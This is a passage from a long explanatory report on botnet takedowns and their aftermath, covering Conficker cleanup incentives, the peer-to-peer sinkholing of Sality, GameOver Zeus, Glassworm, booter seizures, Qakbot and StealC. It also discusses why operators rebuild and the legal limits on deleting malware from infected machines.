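The researchers compared the speed of cleanup with how quickly people were replacing old versions of Windows. If owners did nothing about the worm but bought new computers at the normal rate, infections should have fallen about as fast as the use of XP and Vista. In many countries they fell more slowly. The owners of infected machines were apparently less likely than other people to upgrade. The usage figures, which came from visits to about three million websites, may also have missed old machines that nobody used for browsing. The researchers themselves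 suggested that some of the remaining infections might be on forgotten embedded systems (computers built into other equipment).

### Who pays for cleanup and who benefits

Most owners had little reason to act. Conficker did no real harm to a machine apart from remaining on it and spreading to others, according to Dark Reading's *Microsoft Conficker worm remains ongoing threat*. The journalist Mark Bowden, who wrote a book about the worm, said in PBS's *Book chronicles fight to save web from sophisticated computer worm* that an ordinary person could detect it only by downloading a diagnostic tool. An owner would have to suspect a problem before looking for such a tool.

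Owners did act when the worm disrupted their work. eWeek describes a law firm that called its technician because its internet phones kept failing. He found Conficker on old Windows XP machines on the same network, where the worm's attempts to spread were interfering with the calls. If the calls had not been affected, the firm might never have noticed the worm.

Some computers stayed infected or were reinfected even after their owners were warned. Two North American internet providers told Asghari and colleagues that they notified customers who had Conficker, but some customers ignored repeated notices, and others cleaned their machines and soon caught the worm again. The providers could not legally hand out one removal tool themselves, so they had to send people to several websites. In companies, the worm often came back through weak or stolen passwords. Dark Reading reported that Microsoft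 attributed 92% of infections to such passwords and 8% to missing patches, so a company could install the patch on every machine and still be reinfected.

The provider is in a better position to act than the owner, because it knows which customer is using an infected address, but it has to pay for the work. At the median country's peak infection rate, a provider with a million subscribers would have seen about 1,000 infected addresses in an average hour, and more than 1,000 infected customers over a week. Each customer might need a letter, a phone call and perhaps an hour of help, and may not be grateful for it, having noticed nothing wrong. The work mostly benefits potential victims of the botnet's spam and attacks, nearly all of whom are customers of other providers.

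Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the decision. Sinkholing makes the externality worse in one respect, because once defenders have cut off the operator, the infected machines no longer attack anyone and cleaning them looks even less worthwhile. In February 2014, Jisc, which provides the network for British universities, announced that it had switched off its own monitoring for Conficker (Jisc, 2014). The monitoring produced only a handful of alerts a day and the threat was low, so Jisc judged that the system no longer justified the effort. That was a sensible decision for Jisc, but it left the monitoring to outside groups such as the charity Shadowserver, whose reports Jisc would still pass on.

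Asghari and colleagues think providers shouldn't ignore a botnet just because it has lost its operator, since a machine that still has Conficker is probably open to other malware. They compared six weeks of Conficker addresses with those of GameoverZeus, a newer botnet that was a more serious threat, and found that 15% of the GameoverZeus addresses, about 284,000, were on both lists. Two machines that used the same address at different times could look like one machine with both infections. When they matched the lists day by day, which reduces this error, the overlap was 6%. This is still surprisingly high, since each botnet had infected only a small percentage of subscribers. Providers can therefore use old infections as an easy guide to which customers need help with newer ones.

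### What has worked

Automatic removal doesn't require persuading owners to act. Microsoft's removal tool comes with ordinary Windows updates and deletes common malware without asking the owner to diagnose it. Conficker turned those updates off, and many owners of unlicensed copies of Windows had already done so themselves. The researchers recommended that security updates install by default on all machines, including those running unlicensed copies.

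Finland has the best national record. Its main internet providers, telecoms regulator and national computer emergency team have worked together on notification and cleanup since 2005, and its infection rates have been consistently low for years. But Finland is also rich and technically advanced, so it might have done well anyway. Vietnam credits a government campaign with a 75% fall in the number of addresses connected to botnets, according to VietNamNet. That fall is hard to interpret without a comparison group, because at Conficker's median rate of decay, infections fall by 75% in about three years without a campaign.

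Some internet providers may have reduced infections on their own. The two North American providers that notified their customers had relatively few Conficker infections at the peak, and Asghari and colleagues inferred that the notices had helped, even though many customers ignored them. But providers that send notices may also differ in other ways, such as having customers with newer computers.

The researchers recommended that future national initiatives commit providers to acting on sinkhole data even when a botnet has lost its operator. The same data would show which providers were keeping the commitment. This approach only works if someone keeps the sinkhole running for years, so the researchers also suggested that the initiatives help pay for sinkholes.

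If an owner does not clean a machine after a notice, the provider can also quarantine it by restricting its internet connection. That would give the owner a reason to act, but the provider would still have to pay for the work and deal with annoyed customers.

Quarantine would not suit the industrial machines. Some have no internet connection to cut, and a plant that depends on its connection could not safely go without it while someone looked for a removal tool that still runs on Windows XP.

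## Does the lack of a central server make a botnet unstoppable?

Conficker's operator got around the blocked domain names with a peer-to-peer channel, which needs no central server. This was a second route for Conficker, but other botnets have used peer-to-peer as their main command channel. One of them, Sality, stayed under its operator's control this way for about 17 years, until defenders cut it off from the operator on 31 August 2026.

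### Why one seizure is not enough

Suppose a botnet of 1,000 machines has no server for the police to seize, and each machine keeps a list of ten others, picked at random. The operator gives an instruction to any one machine, which passes it to the ten on its list, and they do the same. If the police seize 100 machines, each of the other 900 still has about nine working contacts on average. The chance that a particular machine has lost all ten is less than one in a billion, so the instruction still spreads through the remaining machines.

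A botnet can also have several independent command channels. If defenders close three of four, the operator can use the fourth to tell the machines where to find replacements. Defenders therefore have to close all four at about the same time. If they have a 90% chance of closing each channel, and the attempts are independent, they would close all four only 66% of the time (0.9⁴).

In both cases the operator keeps control after a partial success by the defenders. Neither case shows that a complete success is impossible.

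### Sality

According to Falliere (2010), in *All-in-One Malware*, Sality first appeared in 2003 as a virus that attached itself to program files and recorded what people typed. Kleissner (2015), in the conference presentation *Sality*, dated its first test peer-to-peer networks to 2008 and the two lasting ones to 2009 and 2010. Sality therefore survived its first five years without a peer-to-peer network, although news reports often credited that design for its 23 years of survival.

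The operator used Sality to install other malicious software on the infected machines, including programs that stole passwords, sent spam or flooded websites with traffic. For the last eight years he mainly installed a program that waited for a victim to copy a cryptocurrency address for a payment, then replaced it with his own. *Peer Pressure* (2026), by CrowdStrike, the American security company that led the technical work, estimates that he stole at least $150,000 this way. That is less than $20,000 a year, though he may have earned more from other programs, and the coins would have been worth far more by January 2025 if he had never spent any. He also occasionally used the botnet for reasons that look personal or political. On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Sality machines attacked a Ukrainian web forum where people were discussing the fighting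 around Kharkiv.

Sality had no central server for defenders to redirect the infected machines away from. But any computer that gave the expected responses could join the network, and the infected machines could not tell a newcomer from a genuine member. This let Sality grow without much attention from its operator, and it also let the defenders in. CrowdStrike's computers joined the network and supplied false information about which other machines belonged to it. The infected machines gradually dropped their real contacts and kept only the defenders' computers, which sent them no instructions. This technique, called peer-to-peer sinkholing, has the same result as sinkholing a domain name, but the defenders have to change the contact lists on the infected machines because there is no domain name to redirect.

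Although Sality had no central server, it depended on a minority of publicly reachable machines to pass instructions along. Most of the infected computers were behind firewalls or routers that stopped outsiders from contacting them directly. CrowdStrike isolated the reachable machines first, and the rest lost touch with the operator as they contacted the sinkholes.

It also depended on ordinary websites. Many of the instructions that the machines passed around were web addresses from which to download more malicious software. Some machines already had such addresses when the operation began, and could have kept downloading from them even after losing contact with the rest of the network. According to CrowdStrike, this is why the operation also targeted domains. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* reports that American agencies seized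 domains in the United States on the same day, while authorities in Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania acted against others hosted in Europe.

Several countries had to take part because the websites were in several countries. Europol, the European Union's police agency, had been helping national forces find and remove parts of Sality's infrastructure since 2017, according to its statement in The Sofia Globe's *Bulgaria takes part in global operation to disrupt Sality botnet* (2026). In the last few weeks the partners held weekly calls to agree on what each would do.

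### How large Sality was

Europol linked more than 11 million distinct IP addresses to Sality over the years and estimated that up to one million machines were infected at its peak. Kapko (2026), in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*, reported the first figure as more than 11 million infected devices. CircleID's *International Operation Disrupts Sality Botnet After More Than Two Decades* separates Europol's two figures and notes that neither describes the botnet's size in August 2026. By then the operator could reach just over 15,000 machines.

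| Figure | What it counts | Who published it |
|---|---|---|
| More than 11 million | Distinct IP addresses linked to Sality over its lifetime | Europol |
| About 4 million | Estimated infections worldwide in 2015 | Kleissner |
| Up to 1 million | Infected machines the operator could reach at the peak | Europol |
| More than 15,000 | Infected machines the operator could reach just before the takedown | CrowdStrike |

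The number of infected devices cannot be calculated from the number of addresses. At Conficker's ratio of addresses to machines, a botnet of a million machines would produce tens of millions of addresses in a year, so Europol's 11 million is probably not a complete record of two decades. Sality may have infected more or fewer than 11 million devices in all. Kleissner's estimate is hard to reconcile with Europol's peak. He may have counted machines that the operator could not reach, or some machines more than once.

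Sality shrank by 98.5%, from a million machines to 15,000, and nearly all of that decline happened before the takedown. A decline that large would take about nine years at the rate Conficker disappeared from the median country, and about 16 at the rate of the slowest countries. Europol did not say when Sality peaked, but Kleissner's figures suggest that it was still very large in 2015, 11 years before the takedown. So people replacing or cleaning their computers could account for most of the decline. Some of it may also be due to the police work that began in 2017, although removing a website does not remove Sality from the machines that download from it.

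### Four channels at once

Three months before the Sality operation, defenders dealt with Glassworm, a botnet with several command channels. It infected software developers' computers through malicious code hidden in add-ons for programming tools and in the shared packages developers use to build programs. Its operators then used passwords stolen from these developers to insert code into more than 300 projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code. A developer's machine often gives access to many other systems, so one infection could lead to others at companies that had never installed the original add-on.

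According to CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* (2026), the Glassworm botnet had four command channels. One consisted of rented servers. The other three ran through public services and networks, which infected machines could check to find out where to get their instructions. If defenders had seized only the servers, the operators could have rented new ones and announced them through the public channels. The defenders also couldn't simply switch off the public services, because those services have many legitimate users.

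CrowdStrike, Google and Shadowserver acted against all four channels at 14:00 UTC on 26 May 2026. Google ran one of the public services, so it could act there without a seizure. CrowdStrike reported that the infected machines could no longer receive instructions or new software, and presented the operation as evidence that defenders can disrupt a botnet without years of court proceedings.

The takedown came fairly soon after Glassworm was discovered. SecurityWeek says researchers first spotted it in October 2025, seven months before the takedown, though CrowdStrike dates its activity to early 2025 at the latest. In those seven months, its operators kept changing programming languages and finding new places to plant their code. The botnet's four channels did not save it, but the takedown may not have stopped the operators for long. By mid-June, researchers at the security company Socket had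 found what looked like a new version, according to Security Point Break's *GlassWorm is Back as GlassWASM, Hiding in Open VSX Extensions* (2026).

### An earlier peer-to-peer takedown

GameOver Zeus, a botnet that stole banking passwords, emerged in 2011 and infected between 500,000 and a million computers, according to estimates cited by Hunton (2014), a law firm. The infected machines communicated over a peer-to-peer network. If a machine could not reach any other, it tried domain names from a generated list, as Conficker did. GameOver Zeus generated 1,000 names a week.

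CrowdStrike's *GameOver* (2014) describes three technical parts of the operation against it, which began on 30 May 2014. Defenders isolated the machines from one another by spreading a list of contacts that the defenders controlled. They sinkholed the fallback names. They also took the operators' servers offline to prevent a response in the first few hours. Earlier that month, Ukrainian authorities had seized and copied command servers in Kyiv and Donetsk, Lincoln Daily News reported, and a civil case in Pennsylvania had produced court orders to seize parts of the network.

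Six weeks later, the U.S. Department of Justice told the court that all or nearly all of the active infected computers were communicating only with the defenders' server. The number of infections had fallen 31%, from 200,407 in June to 137,863 on 7 July, according to CRN's *DOJ*. The criminals had lost control of the botnet even though most of the machines were still infected.

CrowdStrike had put the number of isolated machines at more than two million and called this a lower bound. That is ten times the Justice Department's figure for June. The two may have counted different things. The Justice Department could have counted machines active on one day, for instance, and CrowdStrike every machine it had seen since the operation began. CrowdStrike also warned that other researchers' monitoring tools and earlier attacks on the botnet had made the data unreliable.

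### How much protection decentralisation gave

The best evidence that decentralisation protects a botnet is what happened to Sality between 2017 and 2026. Police forces repeatedly found and removed parts of its infrastructure, but the operator kept control of the rest. A botnet with one server would not have survived losing that server unless the operator could replace it. Tillmann Werner, a CrowdStrike researcher, called the final operation against Sality the "most complex botnet takeover" the company had ever done, according to The Next Web's *CrowdStrike and the FBI are dismantling Sality after 23 years* (2026).

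Decentralisation only partly explains Sality's long life. CrowdStrike also attributes it to the way the virus spread, through infected program files on shared folders and removable drives. Sality could infect new machines without any effort from the operator, so he could neglect the botnet for long periods without losing it. This would have helped Sality survive even with a central server, as long as nobody seized the server.

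CrowdStrike says that the method used against Sality in 2026 belongs to the same class of technique that defenders used against GameOver Zeus in 2014 and against another botnet, Kelihos, in 2017. Years before the takedown, a Symantec researcher had also joined Sality's network with his own program to estimate its size. Counting a network's members is much easier than isolating all of them, and CrowdStrike had to do a lot of further analysis. Still, defenders knew by 2014 that they could join Sality's network and that a similar approach had worked on a larger botnet, and the takedown came 12 years later.

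The most likely reason for the delay is that Sality was not a priority. GameOver Zeus lasted about three years, and its operators made large fraudulent transfers from business bank accounts. Sality's operator apparently made a modest living, and Kleissner complained in 2015 that few people knew about the harm Sality did. This is a guess, since none of the agencies has said why the operation took until 2026. But it would explain the difference between the two cases better than the lack of a central server does, since neither botnet relied on one.

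Sality probably lasted because it was both decentralised and a low priority. A single police force may be able to act against a botnet with one server at little expense, even if the botnet does little damage. To stop Sality, someone had to pay specialists to study the software in detail and then coordinate with authorities in four countries. Governments and companies will do that for a botnet that empties bank accounts, but they may wait a very long time to act against one that steals $20,000 a year. Meanwhile, up to a million computers had a stranger's software on them, and the operator could have sold access to them or used them for something worse.

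### Is "not invincible" right?

CrowdStrike concluded from the Sality operation that peer-to-peer architecture, "long considered a shield against disruption," is "not invincible." This is true, but it was already clear in 2014, when CrowdStrike helped disrupt GameOver Zeus. The Sality case adds only that the approach still worked on a network that had outlasted years of piecemeal police action.

Sality, GameOver Zeus and Glassworm show that a botnet without a single point of control can be cut off from its operator, but three successes don't show how often defenders succeed. Companies and police announce the takedowns that work and have little reason to publicise the botnets they have studied and left alone. Defenders are also most likely to attempt a takedown when they know of a weakness.

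CrowdStrike was also reporting on its own work. It sells security products and announced the Sality takedown at its own conference. The figure of 15,000 machines and the claim that they are now isolated both come from the company. The Justice Department and Europol support its account, but they took part in the operation too, and most press reports repeat what the participants said. The claims are credible, because CrowdStrike published ways for other defenders to check their networks for infected machines, and a false claim would embarrass the company if Sality machines started receiving new software. But there is no equivalent yet of the status report the Justice Department gave the court on GameOver Zeus.

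The reports differ most on whether the result will last. Kapko reported CrowdStrike's claim that the operation had made Sality irrecoverable. The Record's *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* was more cautious, noting that nobody had announced any arrests, the operator was unidentified and at large, and it was unclear whether he would try to rebuild. Both reports can be right, because he may never recover the 15,000 machines but could still infect others with new software. That seems to have happened with Kelihos. According to Krebs on Security, a new version appeared within hours of an earlier version's takedown.

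Cutting off the operator also left the software on the infected machines. CrowdStrike warned that the malicious programs there were still active and that owners should remove them. These presumably include the program that replaces cryptocurrency addresses, which may keep diverting payments to the operator. Sality can still spread through shared files, because it needs no instructions to do so.

The sinkholes now show which machines are infected. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Shadowserver will use this to help internet providers and national agencies find the owners. Some owners will probably ignore the notices, as some did with Conficker. If Sality's last 15,000 infections disappear at the median rate for Conficker, about 1,400 machines will still have it in 2031.

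## How often do operators return after a takedown?

Sality's operator is still free and may try to build another botnet. Many operators have come back after a takedown, but nobody seems to have reliably counted them. The best count is for a related business, websites that sell attacks by subscription. Police seized 48 of these sites in December 2022, and 25 reopened, half of those within 19 hours.

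### Seizing attack services

The websites, known as booters, flood a target of the customer's choice with traffic, usually for five to ten minutes. Prices start at a few dollars a month. Customers include gamers who want to knock an opponent out of an online game and teenagers disrupting a school exam. Booters are not botnets, although some use one, but the police went after them much as defenders go after a botnet's command channel. They seized the domain names and arrested a few people, and most operators remained free to buy new names.

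*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) uses unusually good data on what happened next. The researchers visited every working booter each Monday, followed the operators' Telegram channels for new addresses, and hosted the police notice that replaced the seized sites, which let them count the visitors. Some of them had also helped the police rank the targets, so they were partly judging their own work, though their verdict isn't flattering.

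| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Booters seized | 48 | 11 (nine for the second time) |
| Booters that returned | 25 | 11 |
| Median time to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Median time from buying a new domain to reopening | 8 hours | 2 hours |

All 11 booters returned in May, but nine of them had already come back once, so the police were now dealing mostly with the more determined operators. The full return therefore doesn't show that seizures had stopped working. These operators' earlier practice probably explains why they reopened so quickly once they had a new domain.

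The reopened sites drew 80–90% fewer visits than the old ones, even though most had nearly the same names. Those that reopened after the May seizures drew almost no visits.

The number of attacks recovered anyway. Vu and colleagues used four sets of counts. Two came from honeypots, decoy servers that record attempts to misuse them, in networks called Hopscotch and AmpPot. NETSCOUT, a company that sells protection against attacks, supplied its customers' alerts, and most booters publish their own totals. The researchers fitted a regression to each set:

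log(expected attacks per week) = trend + season + b × takedown

Here "takedown" is 1 in the weeks after the seizures and 0 otherwise, so the estimated change in attacks is e^b − 1. For Hopscotch, b was −0.499, which means 39% fewer attacks than the trend and season would predict. The researchers included a similar term for Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown on this scale. Converting their estimates to percentages gives:

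| Source of the counts | After the December 2022 seizures | Around Christmas 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch | 39% fall | 37% fall |
| AmpPot | 43% fall | 24% rise (not significant) |
| NETSCOUT, attack types typical of booters | 16% fall | 18% fall |
| Booters' own totals | 13% fall | 9% fall (not significant) |

In two of the four sets, the fall over an ordinary Christmas was as large as the fall after the takedown. The other two suggest that the seizures had some effect of their own, and the researchers treat their estimates as an upper bound. They also chose the length of the effect partly by testing which of several lengths fitted the data, which tends to make an effect look stronger than it is.

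The fall lasted about six weeks at most, whatever its size. The May seizures had no statistically significant effect in any of the four sets.

Attacks could recover while the seized sites stayed quiet because customers could switch to other booters. About a quarter of the addresses that visited a seized site also visited at least one other seized site, so many customers evidently knew of several booters. The two major services, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both rounds of seizures, and new small booters opened. Counting returning operators therefore understates how well the booter business survived.

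### Three malware operations in 2015 and 2016

Botnets are harder to follow than booters because botnet operators do not advertise their new addresses. *Marked for Disruption* (Ife, Shen and colleagues, 2021) used reports from 12 million users of Symantec's security software who had agreed to share details of the files they downloaded. The data covered 81.5 million downloads, recorded on one day a week from October 2015 to September 2016. During that year the authorities acted against three malware operations, each with a different result.

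Dridex stole banking passwords. Police had arrested one of its operators before a 60-day sinkholing operation began in October 2015. Dridex's use of servers grew throughout those 60 days and kept growing, with some interruptions, until about the end of February. It then declined for reasons the researchers could not identify.

Dorkbot, a worm that installed other malware, lost servers and domain names in December 2015. Its use of servers fell sharply but briefly, and the number of downloads hardly changed.

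Upatre installed other malware, mainly a banking program called Dyre. In November 2015 Russian police arrested people behind Dyre, and over the next five weeks Upatre's activity fell rapidly. Upatre may have lost its main customer, but the researchers could not establish a link between the arrests and the decline. In April 2016, Upatre started using a new and larger set of domain names.

Ife and colleagues suggest that Dridex's operators may have expanded in "defiance," criminologists' term for responding to punishment by offending more. This is possible, but there are more mundane explanations. The data cover servers that delivered malware to new victims, while the sinkhole may instead have covered servers that sent instructions to machines already infected. The records also begin only about a week before the sinkholing did, so Dridex may already have been growing.

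### A complete takedown may not last

Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues, in *Beheading Hydras*, published in 2013, studied how thoroughly defenders had cut off three targets. They used an internet provider's records of successful domain name lookups in the 14 days around each takedown. They looked for other suspicious names that had pointed to the same servers as the targeted names, and compared the traffic:

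ratio = median daily lookups of the related names / median daily lookups of the targeted names

A ratio well above 1 suggests that defenders missed a lot. For related names that known malware had used, the ratio was 0.91 for the spam botnet Kelihos and 0.98 for a botnet built with the Zeus malware kit. For 3322.org, a domain under which the Nitol botnet's operators had many names, it was 13.8. Microsoft had taken over all of 3322.org and sinkholed the names it considered malicious, but it missed many others, which its own name servers then kept working.

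The researchers judged the Kelihos takedown largely a success, yet new versions of Kelihos appeared soon afterwards, which a 14-day window could not show.

They also examined 45 botnets active in April 2013 and concluded that defenders could disable 42 of them through domain names alone. The paper says these 42 had no backup plan, but its own table lists 17 of them as having a limited set of backup names, which defenders would also have to seize. If these 45 were typical, most botnets of the time were running because nobody had tried to take them down, not because it was technically hard.

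### Qakbot

The August 2023 takedown of Qakbot was probably the most thorough takedown of a large botnet in recent years. Qakbot's operators infected computers, mainly through spam email, and gave access to ransomware gangs, who locked the victims' files and demanded payment. According to the US Justice Department, the FBI got into Qakbot's servers and identified more than 700,000 infected computers, over 200,000 of them in the United States. The FBI redirected the botnet's traffic to its own servers and used them to send the infected machines a command to download an uninstaller.

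A court authorised the Qakbot operation, which combined a takedown with cleanup. Owners of infected machines did not have to do anything, unlike owners of machines with Conficker. The uninstaller removed only Qakbot, so other malware that criminals had installed through Qakbot stayed behind. The authorities also seized $8.6 million in cryptocurrency but announced no arrests.

That December, Microsoft reported a small email campaign spreading a new version of Qakbot. In May 2025, the Justice Department unsealed an indictment of Rustam Gallyamov, a Moscow resident whom it accused of leading the group. Prosecutors allege that he and his partners kept attacking companies after the takedown, as late as January 2025. They allegedly did this without a botnet, by flooding a company's employees with email and then tricking them into granting access to its systems. No court has tried these allegations.

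If these claims are true, the FBI destroyed the botnet but left its operators' business of breaking into companies for ransomware gangs largely intact. A study that tracked only Qakbot infections would count the takedown as a lasting success, with only a slight revival.

### StealC

StealC is a password-stealing program that its makers offer as a service to other criminals. It became a target of Operation Endgame, a campaign that police in several countries have run since 2024 against the malware that ransomware gangs rely on.

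Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026) describes a week of action from 15 to 19 June 2026, in which the authorities attacked StealC and two other services, including Amadey, which criminals use to get into a computer before StealC takes the passwords. On its website, Operation Endgame presents this as a change of strategy, from targeting individual threats to targeting the whole "assembly line." StealC and Amadey had been linked to more than 140,000 infected computers in the first two weeks of May alone.

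*Operation Endgame deals fresh blow to StealC and Amadey malware networks* (Constantinescu, 2026) reports that the June action involved 326 servers and 142 domains, and that the authorities identified and restricted more than €41 million in cryptocurrency.

By November StealC's operators had rebuilt their network. Martin (2026) reports in *European authorities take down SteaIC malware servers for second time this year* that German investigators traced the new network to Virtualine, a "bulletproof" hosting company (one that tolerates criminal customers). The FBI had seized Virtualine in October. In the second week of November, police dismantled more than 100 StealC servers. They made no arrests, brought no charges and seized no cryptocurrency.

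StealC therefore came back in under five months, even though the June operation took down its servers and restricted a large sum of money. It is unclear how fully it recovered. Infosecurity Magazine's *Europol-Led Operation Endgame Takes Down StealC and Amadey Infostealers* reports that Microsoft disrupted more than 200 StealC and Amadey control servers combined in June, but nobody has published StealC's share. The number of servers also doesn't show how many customers had returned. It is too early to tell whether the effects of the November action will last longer than those of the June one.

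Like StealC, DanaBot resurfaced after an earlier round of the campaign disrupted it, according to TechRadar's *Operation Endgame 3.0 push takes down more cybercrime servers, disrupting criminal gangs*.

### Why rebuilding pays

A seizure takes away servers and domain names, which are among the cheapest things an operator has. He still has his skills and usually a copy of his software, and his customers still want the service. Roughly, it pays him to return if

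profit per week × weeks until the next takedown > cost of rebuilding + expected cost of getting caught + what he could earn elsewhere

Suppose a booter earns $2,000 a month. If a seizure closes it for two days, the operator loses about $130 in business and pays perhaps $15 for a new domain. Even monthly seizures would cost only about 7% of revenue. But if 85% of the customers don't find the new site or no longer trust it, the booter earns only $300 a month, which is less than a competent programmer can earn legally.

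Of the 48 booters, 23 never reopened, perhaps because running them was no longer worth the risk. Two of the operators openly gave up, offering their domains and source code for sale or looking for freelance work. One operator wrote that the income was risky and unsustainable now that the police were taking action. Most booters earn very little, so it doesn't take much to make them unprofitable.

Ransomware suppliers are much harder to discourage. The Justice Department said Qakbot's administrators received fees on about $58 million of ransoms in 18 months. New servers cost almost nothing by comparison, and a supplier in Moscow has little reason to expect to be imprisoned in the United States.

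When an operator does quit, other services can take his customers. After police seized 15 booter domains in 2018, a large surviving service absorbed much of the market, whereas after the 2022 takedown the replacements were mostly small. The number of attacks recovered in about six weeks both times.

### What made some takedowns last

Arrests sometimes seem to help. Upatre declined after arrests, while Dridex carried on after losing one operator, perhaps because his colleagues were still free. Ife and colleagues also cite a 2015 study by Benjamin Edwards and others, which modelled spam from internet providers before and after botnet takedowns. Most takedowns had little effect after six weeks, but those in which the authorities seized equipment worked best over the long term.

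The takedown of DNSChanger, malware that sent more than 300,000 computers to false websites, also succeeded. The authorities physically seized its servers in 2011, and American prosecutors charged seven people. Police tend to seize equipment and arrest people in the same operation, so it is hard to tell which of the two keeps operators from returning. Both are also easier in countries that cooperate, where the operators may have been more vulnerable to begin with.

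Seizing money has a weaker record of preventing returns. Operators returned despite the seizure of $8.6 million from Qakbot and the restriction of €41 million in June 2026, although they might have returned faster or on a larger scale with the money. Cutting off future income may work better than taking past profits. Booters' revenue fell significantly when PayPal closed accounts linked to them, but they moved to cryptocurrency.

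Loss of reputation probably hurt the booters more than either. Britain's National Crime Agency made booters look riskier by running fake ones, which let people register and then showed them a police warning. The fake sites attracted about 7,000 visits in two months. Vu and colleagues found that users of a hacking forum warned one another about such traps, and that far fewer people claimed booters were legal than five years earlier.

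Discouraging customers may have a longer effect than seizing sites. From December 2017 to June 2018, the NCA paid for Google advertisements telling people in Britain who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months, while attacks on other countries kept rising. The effect disappeared soon after the advertisements ended, but at a few thousand pounds they were cheap enough to continue.

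Bad publicity matters less to a gang whose customers are already committed criminals. LockBit, a ransomware group, resurfaced a week after a 2024 international operation against it.

### The case for takedowns that do not last

Victims benefit even if the operator comes back. Hopscotch recorded about 20,000 fewer attacks a week after the December 2022 seizures. Over six weeks, that adds up to as many as 120,000 fewer attacks, though Christmas probably caused some of the drop. Police timed the operation for the holidays because more people play games and more attacks happen then, so six weeks of relief does more good in December than in March.

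A takedown can also help people whose information criminals have already stolen. Shadowserver's *StealC Historical Bot Infections Special Report* (2026) passed on data that StealC had probably stolen between July 2025 and June 2026, so that organisations could warn the people affected. Victims who change their passwords in time are protected even if StealC is running again the next day. The November action yielded another 6.4 million stolen credentials. *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (Otto, 2026) attributes these to 6.4 million victims, but Martin's figure of more than 40,000 is more plausible, since one infected computer may hold over a hundred passwords.

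Operators who rebuild have to rent servers, buy domains and contact old customers, and investigators can watch them do it. Carsten Meywirth, who heads the cybercrime department of Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office, said after the November action that anyone who rebuilds "leaves new leads that we will pursue." He has an interest in saying so, but the police did find the new StealC network within months.

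Takedowns also have drawbacks. Ife and colleagues warn that an operator who survives one may come back with a network that is harder to disrupt. The booters seized in May 2023 typically got a new domain working faster than those seized in December, though they were offline for longer overall. Investigators also spend months preparing an operation, time they could have spent on another target. Nobody has measured whether the benefits outweigh these drawbacks, but they probably do for booters, because the police can repeat a seizure with fairly little effort and half the operators quit the first time. The case is weaker for an operation that takes years and leaves a rich and experienced group free.

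### Which returns get counted

None of these results shows how often operators return in general, because the cases are not a random sample. Nadji and colleagues chose recent, high-profile takedowns. Ife and colleagues studied the few takedowns known to have happened during the year their data covered, and point out that botnets targeted for takedown may differ from other botnets.

News coverage also biases estimates of how often operators return. Security companies write about it when a well-known name such as StealC reappears, but there may be nothing to report when an operator retires, so returns look more common than they are. Takedowns can also look more successful than they are, because an operator who returns with new software under a new name may seem to have retired, and failed takedowns may go unannounced. Shirazi planned a database of takedowns that might have helped, but as far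 as Ife and colleagues knew in 2021, he had not yet released it.

The booter study avoids much of this problem because the researchers were already monitoring the sites before the seizures and followed all 48 afterwards, including those that disappeared. But they identified returns mainly from announcements in the booters' old Telegram channels, so some of the 23 operators who seemed to quit could have opened one of the new booters that appeared in the following weeks.

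## Who has the legal power to switch software off?

Anyone who takes over a botnet's command channel may be able to order the infected machines to delete the malware, as the FBI did with Qakbot. Most defenders do not give that order, because the machines belong to people who have done nothing wrong and have not agreed to any changes, and many of the machines are in other countries.

Changing someone else's machine can be a crime. Under American law it is an offence to send a command that intentionally damages a computer without authorisation. In *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41 for a Warrant*, an FBI court filing from 2023, Forry explains that the law counts harm to a program as damage, just as it does harm to data or a whole system. Malware is a program, so on a literal reading deleting it counts as damage. Prosecutors might never bring such a case, but a company would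 have to rely on their goodwill in every country where it cleaned a machine. According to Dark Reading's *Botnet Takedowns Spur Debate Over Effectiveness, Ethics* (2013), David Dittrich, a security engineer at the University of Washington, warned other defenders that their actions might be illegal in their own country or in the country where the computer was.

The French security company Sekoia found that it could make PlugX delete itself. PlugX is the Chinese state-backed malware that the FBI later deleted from American computers. Sekoia had discovered the server that controlled the malware in September 2023, Courthouse News reports. Security Affairs put the number of infections at about 2.5 million, in more than 170 countries. But Sekoia worried about the legal challenges a mass cleanup could bring, according to The Record, so it left the decision to each country's authorities.

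### Routes that leave the infected machines alone

The simplest route is for registries, registrars and hosting companies to act voluntarily, without a court order, as the registries did against Conficker. McColo, a Californian company that hosted control servers for several botnets, went offline in 2008 after its own internet suppliers disconnected it. Five years later the security firm FireEye told Dark Reading that those botnets no longer sent any spam. But a company can act only on its own customers and equipment. It can also refuse to act, and criminals pay "bulletproof" hosts because those hosts do refuse.

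A court can order an unwilling company to act, and even a willing company may prefer to have an order because it gives some protection if a customer sues. Private companies can also ask for these orders. By late 2013 Microsoft had disrupted seven botnets through civil complaints. To sue, it had to claim an injury of its own, which it did partly under the Lanham Act, which protects trademarks. The argument is roughly that criminals exploit Microsoft's name and customers blame Microsoft for the harm. Microsoft also relied on the hacking statute and on the All Writs Act, which lets federal courts issue further orders needed to carry out their decisions. In 2020 it won a preliminary injunction against the Trickbot botnet on similar grounds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Disrupting Botnets* (2024).

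The US government can also bring civil cases under two statutes, one against certain kinds of fraud and another against illegal interception of communications. In 2014 it used both against the GameOver Zeus botnet to make domain registries block the botnet's domain names and redirect its traffic. A botnet that only floods websites with traffic may not be covered by either statute. Two bills in the Congress of 2021–22 would have extended the fraud statute to anyone who damages at least 100 computers in a year, which would cover most botnets.

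Prosecutors can also seize domains and servers. They can do this with a search warrant if a judge finds probable cause, which means a fair probability that the property is connected with a crime. They can also use forfeiture, which lets the government confiscate property used in certain crimes. In 2018 the Justice Department used forfeiture to seize a domain that was part of a botnet's command channel.

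Owners of infected machines raise few objections to these routes, because the authorities take only things that the operator owns or rents. For the same reason, the malware stays on the infected machines.

### Coreflood

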